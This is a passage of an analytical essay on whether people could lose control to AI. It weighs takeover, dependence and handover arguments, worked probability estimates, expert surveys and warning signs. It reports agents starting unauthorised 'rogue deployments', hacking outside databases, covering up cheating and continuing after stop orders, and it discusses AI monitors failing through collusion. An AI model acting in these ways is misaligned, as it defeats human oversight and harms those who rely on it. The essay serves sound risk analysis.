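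The most direct evidence on whether AI agents could *keep* control comes from an earlier METR study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, of agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026) summarises the study as finding that agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", running without the company's permission, but could not make them very hard to stop. This counts against the fifth premise for the models of last March. The study left out indirect ways of undermining human control, which matter more for the dependence argument.

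Developers can also still stop their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. But no hospital or ministry relied on those models yet.

### Barak's "bounded misalignment"

In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak accepts that current models misbehave but denies that they do so in the way a takeover requires. A model might follow the letter of its instructions and miss the point, or be so eager to finish a task that it breaks rules the user obviously cared about. Barak calls such failures "bounded misalignment", since they are still related to the task. Current models do not, by and large, pretend to do one thing while secretly working on an unrelated plan of their own.

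The incidents fit his description well. Mythos 5 was after the data it had been told to find.

Barak also responds to the objection that models are not yet clever enough to scheme. An OpenAI model recently refuted the planar unit-distance conjecture, an 80-year-old geometry problem, and even the summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. The model could evidently carry out a long plan, so if scheming came automatically with that ability, we might have seen it by now.

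The practical benefit is that AI can monitor AI. If one model does a task and a second checks it, they have different instructions and no common plan, so there is no reason for the second to hide the first's bad behaviour. Adding checkers helps if their mistakes are unrelated. If each misses 20 per cent of bad behaviour, three will all miss the same case only 0.8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they all miss the same cases, because they share a blind spot or are colluding, the figure stays at 20 per cent however many there are.

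Barak mostly considers collusion, but AI monitors could also fail together without colluding, for example because a company trained them all on the same data. Anyone relying on AI monitors should therefore find out how often the monitors miss the same things.

Barak gives no precise definition of bounded misalignment, does not claim to have proved that current misalignment is bounded, and says that scheming could still emerge in more capable models. He also thinks that bounded misalignment could be extremely harmful in high-stakes work, such as using AI to build its successors. He expects misalignment in such work to grow or shrink over time, because it would take a remarkable coincidence for it to stay the same. For example, if each generation of AI has 0.8 times the misalignment of the one before, about a tenth is left after ten generations. If each has 1.2 times as much, misalignment grows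 about sixfold. Barak is optimistic that developers can make it shrink, but says that this "remains to be seen".

His argument is good evidence against a deliberate takeover by the models he describes, but it is much weaker evidence against the other two arguments, which don't depend on a scheming AI.

### Whether AI would want a fight

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* objects that there is little sign, even in the Hugging Face case, of AI agents acting of their own volition. The essay accepts that the agents broke instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating. It claims no special expertise in AI, and expects the new risks to look a lot like old ones.

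The takeover argument doesn't depend on AI having volition in any deep sense, though talk of AI desires can mislead. A chess program has no desires, but it will still take your queen if that helps it win. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise hold that catastrophe requires neither consciousness nor hostility.

A commenter on the forum post *the argument for near term human disempowerment through ai* raises a more interesting objection. The commenter argues that social scientists have well-tested models of why wars happen, and that these rarely predict war as the normal outcome, even between parties with different goals and unequal power. Fighting uses up resources, so both sides usually do better by making a deal. AI systems with goals of their own might therefore trade with people instead of overthrowing them.

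James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that deals can fail when one side is growing stronger, because it cannot credibly promise not to demand more later. AI systems that improve every few months would be an extreme case. A deal that kept the peace could still leave people subjugated, just as a city that sensibly surrenders to a much stronger army is then ruled by it.

### The dependence argument

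This argument drops every assumption about what AI systems want:

1. Organisations adopt AI wherever it is cheaper or better.
2. They stop paying for the people, skills and records they would need to work without it.
3. Giving up AI therefore becomes more expensive every year.
4. Anyone who gives it up alone falls behind rivals who do not.
5. So nobody gives it up, even if most would prefer that everyone did.

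The best-known case against this picture is "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades, and reject treating it as a new species. They argue that inventing a method is quick, but building useful products takes longer, and reorganising work around them takes longer still. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. People would therefore have time to notice and correct problems.

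Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that however intelligent an AI system is, it has only the power people give it. People can limit that power with audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic cut-offs, as they do with other dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI. They argue that a system that badly misread its instructions would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with a major one. They also doubt that competition always rewards recklessness. Cruise, a robotaxi company, lost its permit in California in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and its owner later stopped funding the service. Waymo, which had been more careful, kept expanding.

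In a September 2025 guide to the essay, they clarified that "normal" does not mean trivial or predictable. Two months later they wrote an article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI takeover. Both groups agreed that alignment is unsolved and that AI must not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI as capable as people at nearly everything would not be a normal technology if it were developed and deployed soon.

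That last concession matters because AI has advanced so quickly since. Their point about adoption has held up reasonably well in the civilian economy, where large gains in coding have led to much smaller gains in finished software. It looks weaker for armies. Choosing targets is among the most dangerous tasks, yet the US military already used a language model for it in the war with Iran.

More importantly, slow adoption does not prevent dependence, and normal technologies are the kind that people become unable to abandon. Electricity spread over decades, with plenty of time for correction, yet no modern country could now give it up.

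### Removing AI from a tax office

Governments have already withdrawn automated systems from tax work. The Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to help select childcare benefit claims for investigation, and wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped using the algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Compensating the families took years, but withdrawing the algorithm was easy because it only picked out cases and people still did the rest of the work.

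Suppose instead that a country lets AI do all its tax assessment. It used to employ 10,000 assessors but has stopped hiring, and each year a tenth of the remaining people who can do the job retire or forget how. The country collects $100 billion a year in tax. Employers send in $60 billion of that automatically, and the other $40 billion depends on assessing returns. The country then discovers that the AI has been favouring certain companies, and switches it off.

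To replace it, the country has to train people. Suppose training takes two years, and each experienced assessor can train two newcomers while still doing a full day's work. The number of assessors then triples every two years. Until there are 10,000 again, the country loses a share of the $40 billion proportional to the shortfall in assessors.

| Years since automation | Assessors left | Years to rebuild | Revenue lost |
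|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5,900 | 2 | $33 billion |
| 10 | 3,500 | 2 | $52 billion |
| 20 | 1,200 | 4 | $121 billion |
| 30 | 420 | 6 | $196 billion |

After five years, the mistake costs a third of a year's revenue, which a government could borrow, but after thirty it costs nearly two years' revenue. The figures are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. As skills are lost, there are fewer people to do the work and fewer to teach it. Once nobody with the skills is left, the country has to learn from old manuals or from abroad.

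Besides teachers, the new assessors would need computers that the old system did not run and records that a person can read. If the AI had settled millions of disputes by its own reasoning, it might be unclear what anyone owed. Parliament would have to pass a budget with a shortfall while the companies that had benefited from the old system lobbied to bring it back.

The table may also be optimistic in assuming that newcomers can learn everything the old staff knew. When the United States tried in the 2000s to resume production of a material for nuclear warheads, code-named Fogbank, it had kept few records and few of the people who had made it. After years of difficulty, engineers discovered that the original process had worked partly because of an impurity, which the original makers had never known was important.

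The cost of taking control back depends heavily on whether the country can trust the AI while it trains people to replace it. If it can, it leaves the system running and pays only their wages. At $80,000 each, 10,000 assessors cost $0.8 billion a year, which is small next to any loss in the table. Reversal becomes ruinous in an emergency, when the country has to switch the AI off before the replacements are ready. The takeover and dependence arguments reinforce each other here, because people with more reason to distrust a system have less time to replace it gradually.

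Taking back control of a power grid would leave less room for error than taking back a tax office, because electricity supply has to match demand from second to second. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, operated the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them. A grid in which AI balanced millions of batteries and solar panels might have no manual mode.

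### Whether rivals punish those who withdraw

The fourth premise of the dependence argument is much stronger for companies than for countries. A firm that doubles its costs can go bankrupt within a year, but states seldom disappear because they are inefficient. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in April 2023, while France kept its own. Germans still argue about how this affected electricity prices, but their country remains independent. In the tax example, some businesses might move to a neighbouring country with a cheaper system, which would be costly, but the state could survive it.

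War is the exception because, as Warwick argued, a country that removed AI from its air defences while a hostile neighbour kept its own would be exposed. Military rivalry therefore supports the dependence argument more strongly than commercial competition does, and it also affects civilian systems that the army relies on.

Even where all five premises hold, they show only that people cannot stop using AI, not that AI rules them. In the tax office example, parliament could still change the rates and the system would apply them. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish handing over authority from losing real influence and from losing any realistic way of restoring it, and each step needs its own evidence. The favoured companies in the example show how people might start to lose real influence, because the system would determine what companies actually paid, even though parliament set the official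 rates.

### The handover argument

People might also give up control on purpose. The reasoning goes like this:

1. AI comes to make better decisions than people in more and more areas.
2. People see this and let it decide.
3. Overruling it starts to look irresponsible, like overruling a good doctor.
4. In the end, people also let it decide whether they should take authority back.

The last step is the only one that makes the arrangement permanent. Someone could accept the other three and still keep a way out.

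The argument already has defenders, as the case for well-aligned AI rulers in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* shows.

Letting AI complete a task is different from letting it govern, but the difference can be hard to see. It is clear when a passenger lets a car drive, because the passenger has chosen the destination and can get out. It is less clear in a tax office. Assessing one return is a task, but a system that assesses every return, settles the disputes and interprets unclear laws is doing a good deal of governing, even though no single step would have looked like a transfer of power. Barak thinks a future under the control of AI, or of a few unelected people, would be bad even if everyone were well off, and he is wary of any plan that gives more control to a "good" AI.

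In *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013), the philosopher Michael Huemer imagines a sinking lifeboat whose passengers refuse to bail out the water. One person who understands the danger may be justified in forcing them to, but this does not entitle him to give orders about other things, or to be obeyed when he is wrong. Huemer was writing about human governments, and most philosophers find his conclusion, that no state has real authority, too strong. But one can reject that conclusion and still accept that better judgement in one emergency does not earn a general right to rule. If an AI system had been right about a pandemic, people would have reason to listen to it about pandemics, but it would not have gained the right to govern them.

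A defender of handover could answer that a lifeboat is a poor model for a world in which AI is almost always right about nearly everything. In that world, more people would die if humans insisted on making the decisions. That is a strong reason to follow AI's advice, but keeping the power to stop following it would do little harm as long as people rarely used it.

Newfoundland shows what can happen when a country gives up self-government and someone else controls its return. In 1933 Newfoundland was a dominion of the British Empire, close to bankruptcy after the First World War and the Depression. Its legislature voted to suspend self-government, and from 1934 a commission appointed by Britain ran the country. Britain promised to restore self-government once Newfoundland could support itself again. Military spending during the Second World War made it solvent, but Britain waited until the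 war was over, and Newfoundlanders did not vote on their future until 1948. They chose, by about 52 to 48 per cent, to join Canada rather than restore self-government.

They did get their say after fourteen years, and many were content with the result. But Britain decided when the condition had been met, and it had only a limited interest in keeping control. An AI system that judged when people were ready to govern again might lack that reason to give up control.

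In Rome, people waited too long to try to take control back. Augustus ended the Republic but kept the Senate, the consuls and, for a time, the elections. When guards murdered the emperor Caligula in AD 41, hardly anyone alive could remember the Republic. Senators met and discussed restoring it, and they still had its legal tradition and buildings, but the imperial guard had already chosen Claudius as the next emperor. The few troops on the Senate's side soon deserted, and the debate was over within about two days.

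## How to estimate the probability

A probability for the compound scenario means little without a defined outcome and a date. In the example below, the outcome is that people lose control of AI by 2100 and AI systems then hold lasting authority over most of the world's population. The estimate depends on how likely each of the three pressures is to become severe, how likely people then are to lose control, and how likely that loss is to be permanent.

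### A worked example

The numbers in this table are inventions to show the method, not findings.

| Input | Probability |
|---|---|
| Armies delegate so much to AI that commanders can no longer check it | 0.5 |
| The economy fragments, both between blocs and within societies | 0.4 |
| Misuse shifts power to people who no longer need others' cooperation | 0.4 |
| People then lose control of AI | 0.3 |
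| The loss is permanent | 0.3 |

The probability of losing control is conditional on the pressures already being severe, and the probability of permanence is conditional on having already lost control.

Suppose the scenario needs all three pressures and they are independent, so that none makes another more or less likely. The probability is then

0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0072,

or 0.72 per cent, about one chance in 140.

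Full independence is unlikely, if only because military rivals so often restrict trade with each other. Suppose instead that economic fragmentation has a probability of 0.6 once armies have delegated heavily, and that power-shifting misuse has a probability of 0.7 once both have happened. The answer rises to

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0189,

or 1.9 per cent. Correlation can only raise it so far. All three pressures cannot occur together more often than the least likely of them occurs at all, which is 40 per cent of the time, so the most that correlation could produce is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 3.6 per cent.

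The scenario might also need only two of the pressures. If they are independent, the probability of military delegation and fragmentation without misuse is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12. The probability is also 0.12 for delegation and misuse without fragmentation, 0.08 for fragmentation and misuse without delegation, and 0.08 for all three. These add up to 0.40, and multiplying by 0.3 twice gives 3.6 per cent again. This estimate is probably a little high, because it assumes that people are as likely to lose control under two pressures as under three.

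The next table varies the last two inputs, the probabilities that people lose control and that the loss is permanent, between 0.1 and 0.6.

| Pressures needed | Both 0.1 | One 0.1, one 0.3 | Both 0.3 | One 0.3, one 0.6 | Both 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, independent | 0.08% | 0.24% | 0.72% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| All three, correlated | 0.21% | 0.63% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 7.6% |
| Any two, independent | 0.4% | 1.2% | 3.6% | 7.2% | 14.4% |

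Changing how the pressures combine multiplies the estimated probability by at most five, while raising each of the last two inputs from 0.1 to 0.6 multiplies it by 36. Even if all three pressures were certain, the other original inputs would give a probability of 9 per cent.

Some of this is just arithmetic, since multiplying one factor by six multiplies the product by six. But the wider range for the last two inputs is justified, because armies, trade restrictions and coups have a history to learn from, whereas nobody has seen people permanently lose control to AI. Each pressure also matters less when any two are enough, because another can take its place. Raising military delegation from 0.1 to 0.6 then raises the estimate only from 1.9 to 4.0 per cent.

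The result excludes other routes to rule by AI, since a misaligned system could take over even a peaceful and prosperous world. It may also overstate how much risk people could remove by preventing the pressures, because they might lose control without them. If the probability of losing control in a calm world were 0.2, the pressures would add only 0.1. In the correlated version, preventing them would then reduce the risk by 0.21 × 0.1 × 0.3, or about 0.6 percentage points, rather than 1.9.

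### Why a detailed story feels likelier

Adding a detail to a story can never make it more probable, but people often find the more detailed version more convincing. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated it in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) by asking 142 students about an imaginary woman, Linda. She was 31, outspoken and very bright, and had cared deeply about social justice as a philosophy student. The students were asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the feminist bank teller, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

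Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean one who was not a feminist, which would make their answer reasonable. That can't explain another experiment in the same paper, in which nobody saw both options. In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that the two superpowers would break off relations. The average answer was 0.14 per cent for the break alone and 0.47 per cent for the invasion and the break together. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, so they found the break easier to imagine.

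Boaz Barak's outline could affect readers in the same way. A war over AI seems more believable when it follows a terrorist attack, an American ban and a secret Chinese programme, but a war that follows those exact steps is less likely than a war over AI with any cause.

A written estimate contains the mistake if the probability rises as the writer adds causes, or if a whole story gets a higher probability than one of its parts. For example, if a writer gives 5 per cent to rule by AI following an arms race, mass unemployment and a coup, but only 3 per cent to rule by AI by any route, at least one of those numbers must be wrong. One precaution is to estimate the outcome on its own before writing the story. It may also help to ask in how many of 100 possible futures the outcome and the story would each happen, since Tversky and Kahneman found that far fewer people make the mistake when they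 estimate counts.

### Why a long list of steps makes it look unlikely

Splitting a claim into steps can cause the opposite error, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. His example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, and gave him at best a 50 per cent chance at each, which multiplies to about 2 per cent overall. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four, so on Silver's numbers he had a 25 per cent chance of passing the other two. Prediction markets gave him about 75 per cent, and he won the nomination.

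Each stage's probability should be conditional on all the earlier stages having happened. *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) quotes Yudkowsky's guess that Silver estimated the probabilities of the later stages from what he thought of Trump in 2015. But a candidate who reaches the fifth stage has already won several primaries, so he is stronger than he looked at the start.

The same thing could happen with the last input in the worked example. Someone thinking about today's world, where companies and ministries can still hire people to replace an AI system, might give permanence a probability of 0.05. But the input is the probability of permanence in a world where people have already lost control, and have probably also lost many of the skills needed to do an AI system's work.

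People also avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so each extra step tends to lower the answer. Suppose an estimator splits the single judgement that people lose control, originally given 0.3, into five smaller steps. Each step would need a probability of about 0.79 to produce the same result. If the estimator gives each one 0.6, their product is only 0.08, and the correlated answer falls from 1.9 to 0.5 per cent without any new evidence.

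A long list of steps that all have middling probabilities is therefore a warning sign, particularly if the writer doesn't say that each probability assumes the earlier steps have happened. Presenting every step as essential is also suspicious, since the outcome may be possible without some of them.

Yudkowsky's recommendation never to use this style of reasoning, reported in *Multiple-Stage Fallacy*, goes too far. One failed forecast is weak evidence against a method, and the same page says that a low probability for Trump may have been reasonable in 2015. Without separate steps, readers could not see that the worked example depends mainly on its last two inputs.

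Listing alternative routes to an outcome can correct an estimate that is too low, but it can also make the estimate too high. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that a long enough list of routes can make almost anything look likely. For example, ten routes to rule by AI, each with a 5 per cent probability, seem to add up to 50 per cent. The chance that at least one of them happens is about 40 per cent if they are independent, but may be barely above 5 per cent if they all require the same hidden misalignment.

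### What researchers and forecasters have said

In October 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran the largest survey discussed here. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues), which appeared two years later, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and in October 2025 described those results as "coming soon".

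The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. The panel had 339 experts in late 2025, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers the panel's answers from May and June. Its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a 2023 project that brought together 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts to find out why they disagreed.

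For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate 24 dangers over three rounds in autumn 2025. Between rounds, the specialists saw one another's anonymous reasoning and could change their answers. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at Anthropic, gave a personal estimate in September 2026, which Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

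| Source | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same, because people cannot control AI | Median 10% |
| Grace and colleagues | The same as the first row, within 100 years | Median 5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, panel | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median expert 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
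| Forecasting Research Institute, sceptics and worried experts | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | Median 0.12% and 20% |
| Saeri and colleagues | AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks cause a catastrophe by 2030 | Mean 21% |
| Hubinger, in Axios | Human extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

None of these questions is about the compound scenario. Hubinger's figure is for extinction only, and the panel's is for mass death. In the study of sceptics and worried experts, "collapse" meant a population below 1 million, or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. Billions of people living comfortably under AI rule would not count as a catastrophe by that definition.

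Only Grace and colleagues include disempowerment, and they combine it with extinction. A researcher who worries only about extinction can give the same answer as one who expects people to survive under permanent AI rule, so we can't tell how much of the 5 per cent is for each outcome.

The specialists surveyed by Saeri and colleagues came closest to estimating the probability of the compound scenario, because they rated several of its parts separately. If governments and companies took no new precautions, they gave a 16.6 per cent chance that competition between AI developers or states would cause a catastrophe within five years. They gave 18.0 per cent for the concentration of power and 21.0 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.6 per cent, but this is not a meaningful estimate for the compound scenario. Each figure is the probability of a catastrophe,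 not of a pressure that might lead to one, and a single cyberattack costing more than $100 billion would count as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues also warn that they did not ask about joint probabilities and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel one question about political power. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert gives a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, will become authoritarian by 2040. This would be disempowerment by human rulers, so the estimate is more relevant to the input on misuse than to the probability that AI itself takes charge.

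### How far to trust the answers

Two of the medians from Grace and colleagues look like an example of the conjunction fallacy. Researchers gave a median of 5 per cent for AI causing human extinction or disempowerment, but 10 per cent for this happening because people cannot control AI. The second cannot be more probable than the first, because it is only one way for the first to happen. Different researchers, chosen at random, answered each question, much as in the experiment about Poland. The difference between their answers is smaller than the medians suggest. About 51 per cent of researchers gave at least 10 per cent when the question mentioned control, compared with 47 per cent when it did not. Because people favour round numbers, that small shift was enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

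A common criticism is that worried researchers are more likely to answer such surveys, and about 15 per cent of those invited took part. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and that researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5 per cent. This is a good reply to the claim that activists produced the result, but it is less reassuring about accuracy, since people who had barely considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else.

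Self-selection can greatly affect estimates when the topic is obvious. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer to a similar question was about 50 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

The specialists questioned by Saeri and colleagues rated only the dangers they knew about, so they may have been more worried than outsiders. In earlier studies, experts on a danger have often given extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did. This doesn't prove the experts wrong, because nobody can yet check forecasts for 2100.

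Hubinger knows more than most forecasters about the newest AI systems, but he is only one person, and his field attracts people who worry about AI. According to Gaydio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he also said that "the risk from present models is low". He worries instead about superintelligence, which he thinks could arise as AI helps build more intelligent versions of itself.

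Axios points out that people inside an AI company may use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, whereas hardly anyone would board a plane with a 10 per cent chance of crashing. Both readings are understandable, and the public cannot tell from the number alone which one is meant.

### Why sceptics and worried experts disagree

The 22 people in the Forecasting Research Institute's study had eight weeks to try to persuade one another. The sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters, typically spent 80 hours on the task, while the worried experts typically spent 31 hours. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried experts' fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap.

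The two groups largely agreed about what AI would be able to do. Both gave a probability of about 90 per cent that AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon AI would go far beyond that, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

The sceptics and the worried experts gave much closer answers over a longer period. For the next thousand years, the sceptics' median probability that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being was 30 per cent, and the worried experts' was 40 per cent. Both groups also estimated when AI would replace humans as the main force determining the future. The worried experts' median was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

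That question comes closest in any of these studies to covering disempowerment on its own. It doesn't cover subjugation, because people might willingly hand over most decisions and keep a way to take them back. But the answers suggest that someone can think extinction by 2100 is unlikely and still expect humans to lose their leading role eventually. The sceptics' figure of 0.12 per cent is therefore not evidence that people will stay in charge.

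The groups also reasoned differently. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of humans wiped out many large animals. The worried experts put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. One commenter on the study suggests that they partly have to, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it would happen, while a sceptic can cite the historical record. Another replies that long arguments about the future have usually been wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

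That exchange matters for the compound scenario, which has more steps than most. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. One of the most informative questions the participants identified was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap by 2030, so most of the disagreement will probably remain despite the evidence that arrives in the next few years.

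### Whether to give a number at all

Narayanan and Kapoor, who think of AI as a normal technology, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base decisions on these probabilities. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a giant asteroid from the many small ones and the physics of an impact. For human extinction caused by AI, forecasters have neither similar past events nor a reliable theory, so they can only offer a personal judgement.

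A forecaster's good record on other questions is also weak evidence that their estimate here is accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 per cent. The second would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times too high. Yet under a common scoring rule, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably which forecaster was better.

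They also argue, on political grounds, that a government owes people an explanation when it restricts their freedom, and that a number nobody can justify is not an explanation. They don't object to forecasting as research or to private companies using it.

Their criticism applies unevenly to the compound scenario. Past cases can help in judging whether rivals will restrict trade or whether a leader will abuse emergency powers, but there are none for a permanent loss of control to AI. The criticism is therefore strongest against the two inputs that matter most.

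Katja Grace defends the survey in AI Impacts' guide to it by arguing that every policy already rests on guesses about the future, and that a large group's stated guesses are often better than an official's unstated ones. But she advises treating the results as rough. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus adds in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that stated probabilities let others check who has been right.

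A government's decisions can imply a probability of subjugation even if no official has estimated one. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and would cut the probability by a tenth, and a government values avoiding subjugation at $100 trillion. The safeguard is worth buying if the probability is above 0.01 per cent, so a government that believes the safeguard works but turns it down is acting as if the probability were lower. Similarly, a minister who prepares for only one of the 2030 scenarios written by British officials has made a judgement about likelihood, even though the officials gave the scenarios no likelihoods.

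Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that numerical estimates are unreliable here, because no forecaster's record can show whether the true probability is 0.001 per cent or 1 per cent. They would be right, but the government still has to decide whether to buy the safeguard. Giving a number doesn't make the judgement any better founded, but it lets other people see the judgement, find the input they disagree with and work out how much it matters. That is a good reason to publish an estimate with all its inputs, but it doesn't justify putting the final percentage in a law.

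Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, suggests stating how much evidence a probability estimate is based on. If you have seen only three sides of a die, one with a star and two blank, you know that the probability of rolling a star is at least 1/6, which Lohn calls "belief". The three unseen sides could also have stars, so the probability could be as high as 4/6, which Lohn calls "plausibility". You might reasonably estimate it at 1/3, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star, but that figure alone doesn't show that half the die is unseen.

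Lohn divides a judgement into evidence for an outcome, evidence against it and ignorance, which add up to 1. The probability is the evidence for the outcome as a share of the evidence for and against. In the worked example, military delegation might have 0.4 for, 0.4 against and 0.2 ignorance, which gives a probability of 0.5. Permanence might have 0.03 for, 0.07 against and 0.9 ignorance, which gives 0.3. Its belief (the evidence for) would be only 0.03 and its plausibility (the evidence for plus ignorance) 0.93, so a minister who saw both figures would know that the 0.3 was mostly a guess.

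Lohn accepts that experts would still be putting numbers on something nobody can measure. The method's results can also differ widely depending on what the experts mean by their numbers. In one of his examples, two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent certain of a catastrophe. If the remaining 85 and 80 per cent represent ignorance, their combined belief in a catastrophe is 32 per cent. If the remainder represents evidence against a catastrophe, the combined figure is 3 or 4 per cent, depending on the rule for combining the judgements. Anyone collecting estimates of the compound scenario should therefore ask each expert what the remainder means before averaging the estimates.

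## Warning signs and ways to interrupt the path

People could learn much of what they don't know about the compound scenario by watching for it, because most of its steps would show up in records that someone keeps or could keep.

### Signs to watch

| Step | Measure | Source of data | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military delegation | Time officers spend on each AI recommendation, and share of planted errors they catch | Military logs, checked by parliaments | Seconds per target, with most errors missed | Nearly all errors caught, even on busy days |
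| Rival blocs | Share of world imports under import measures | WTO | Well above the 19.7% of 2025 | Back towards 12.6% |
| Division within societies | Share of state revenue from wages | Tax authorities, OECD | Falls several points in five years | Stays level while AI spreads |
| Misuse | Emergency powers still in force after their first end date | Official gazettes, court rulings | Repeated renewals | Powers lapse on time |
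| Loss of control | How long AI agents keep running after a stop order | Company incident reports, outside evaluators | Hours or days, more than once | Prompt stops in surprise tests |
| Permanence | Drills in running a service without AI | Regulators of power, health and tax | Drills fail, or nobody holds them | A week-long surprise drill succeeds |

When officers quickly approve the targets a system proposes, they may be careless or the system may be very good, and planted errors can help show which. Airports have the same problem with staff who watch X-ray screens all day and hardly ever see a weapon, so their software sometimes inserts a picture of one to test whether they notice. An army could similarly insert a hospital into a list of proposed targets, provided that it removed the hospital before anyone fired.

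The trade and tax figures already exist. Income tax and social contributions bring in roughly half of tax revenue in rich countries, though analysts would have to separate out the tax on investment income. Armies and AI companies hold most of the other data, and would probably release it only if required by law.

How much a sign should change an estimate depends on how much more likely the sign is in one scenario than in the other. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that drills would fail 80 per cent of the time if a loss of control would be permanent, and 40 per cent of the time if it would not. Someone who starts with a 0.3 probability of permanence should raise it to 0.46 after a failed drill or lower it to about 0.13 after a successful one. In the correlated version of the worked example, the overall estimate would rise from 1.9 to 2.9 per cent after a failure, or fall to 0.8 per cent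 after a success. A successful drill can therefore be more informative than a failed one. The drill has to be a surprise, because an operator with a month's notice can bring back retired staff for the day.

### Attempts to measure influence and dependence

Researchers have proposed several indices, but none yet measures what matters most here. *AI-Native Autonomous Infrastructure (ANAI)* (2026) defines an Autonomy Index as the average of four components, each scored from 0 to 1, including the share of operational decisions that go through without a human override and the system's capacity to modify itself. Electricity scores about 0 on this index, although no modern country could give it up, because the index measures how independently a system acts and does not measure how much people depend on it. Averaging can also hide a high score on one component. A system whose decisions humans never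 overrode would score only 0.25 if it scored 0 on the other three components.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) proposes a Dependency Ratio, which is the quality of the AI's work alone divided by the quality of the work that a person and the AI do together. If the AI scores 72 alone and the pair scores 80, the ratio is 0.9, which the paper treats as a sign that the AI dominates. If the pair scores only 60, the ratio is 1.2, and the person is making the work worse. The paper's simulation assumes a fixed score for the AI instead of measuring it. The ratio also leaves out how well the person would do alone, which a country needs to know before it switches off an AI system.

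*The enrichment paradox* (2026) considers what happens when people lose access to AI. It models a threshold of AI capability beyond which dependence becomes irreversible, and measures capability by dividing AI's scores on tests such as medical and bar exams by those of human experts. Passing the bar exam takes much less than running a court, so the ratio probably exaggerates how replaceable people are. The paper also cites an experiment in which students who had practised with GPT-4 and then lost access to it did 17 per cent worse than students who had never had it, and calls this genuine deskilling. But the students were still learning the material, so the experiment shows that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill, not that it makes them lose one.

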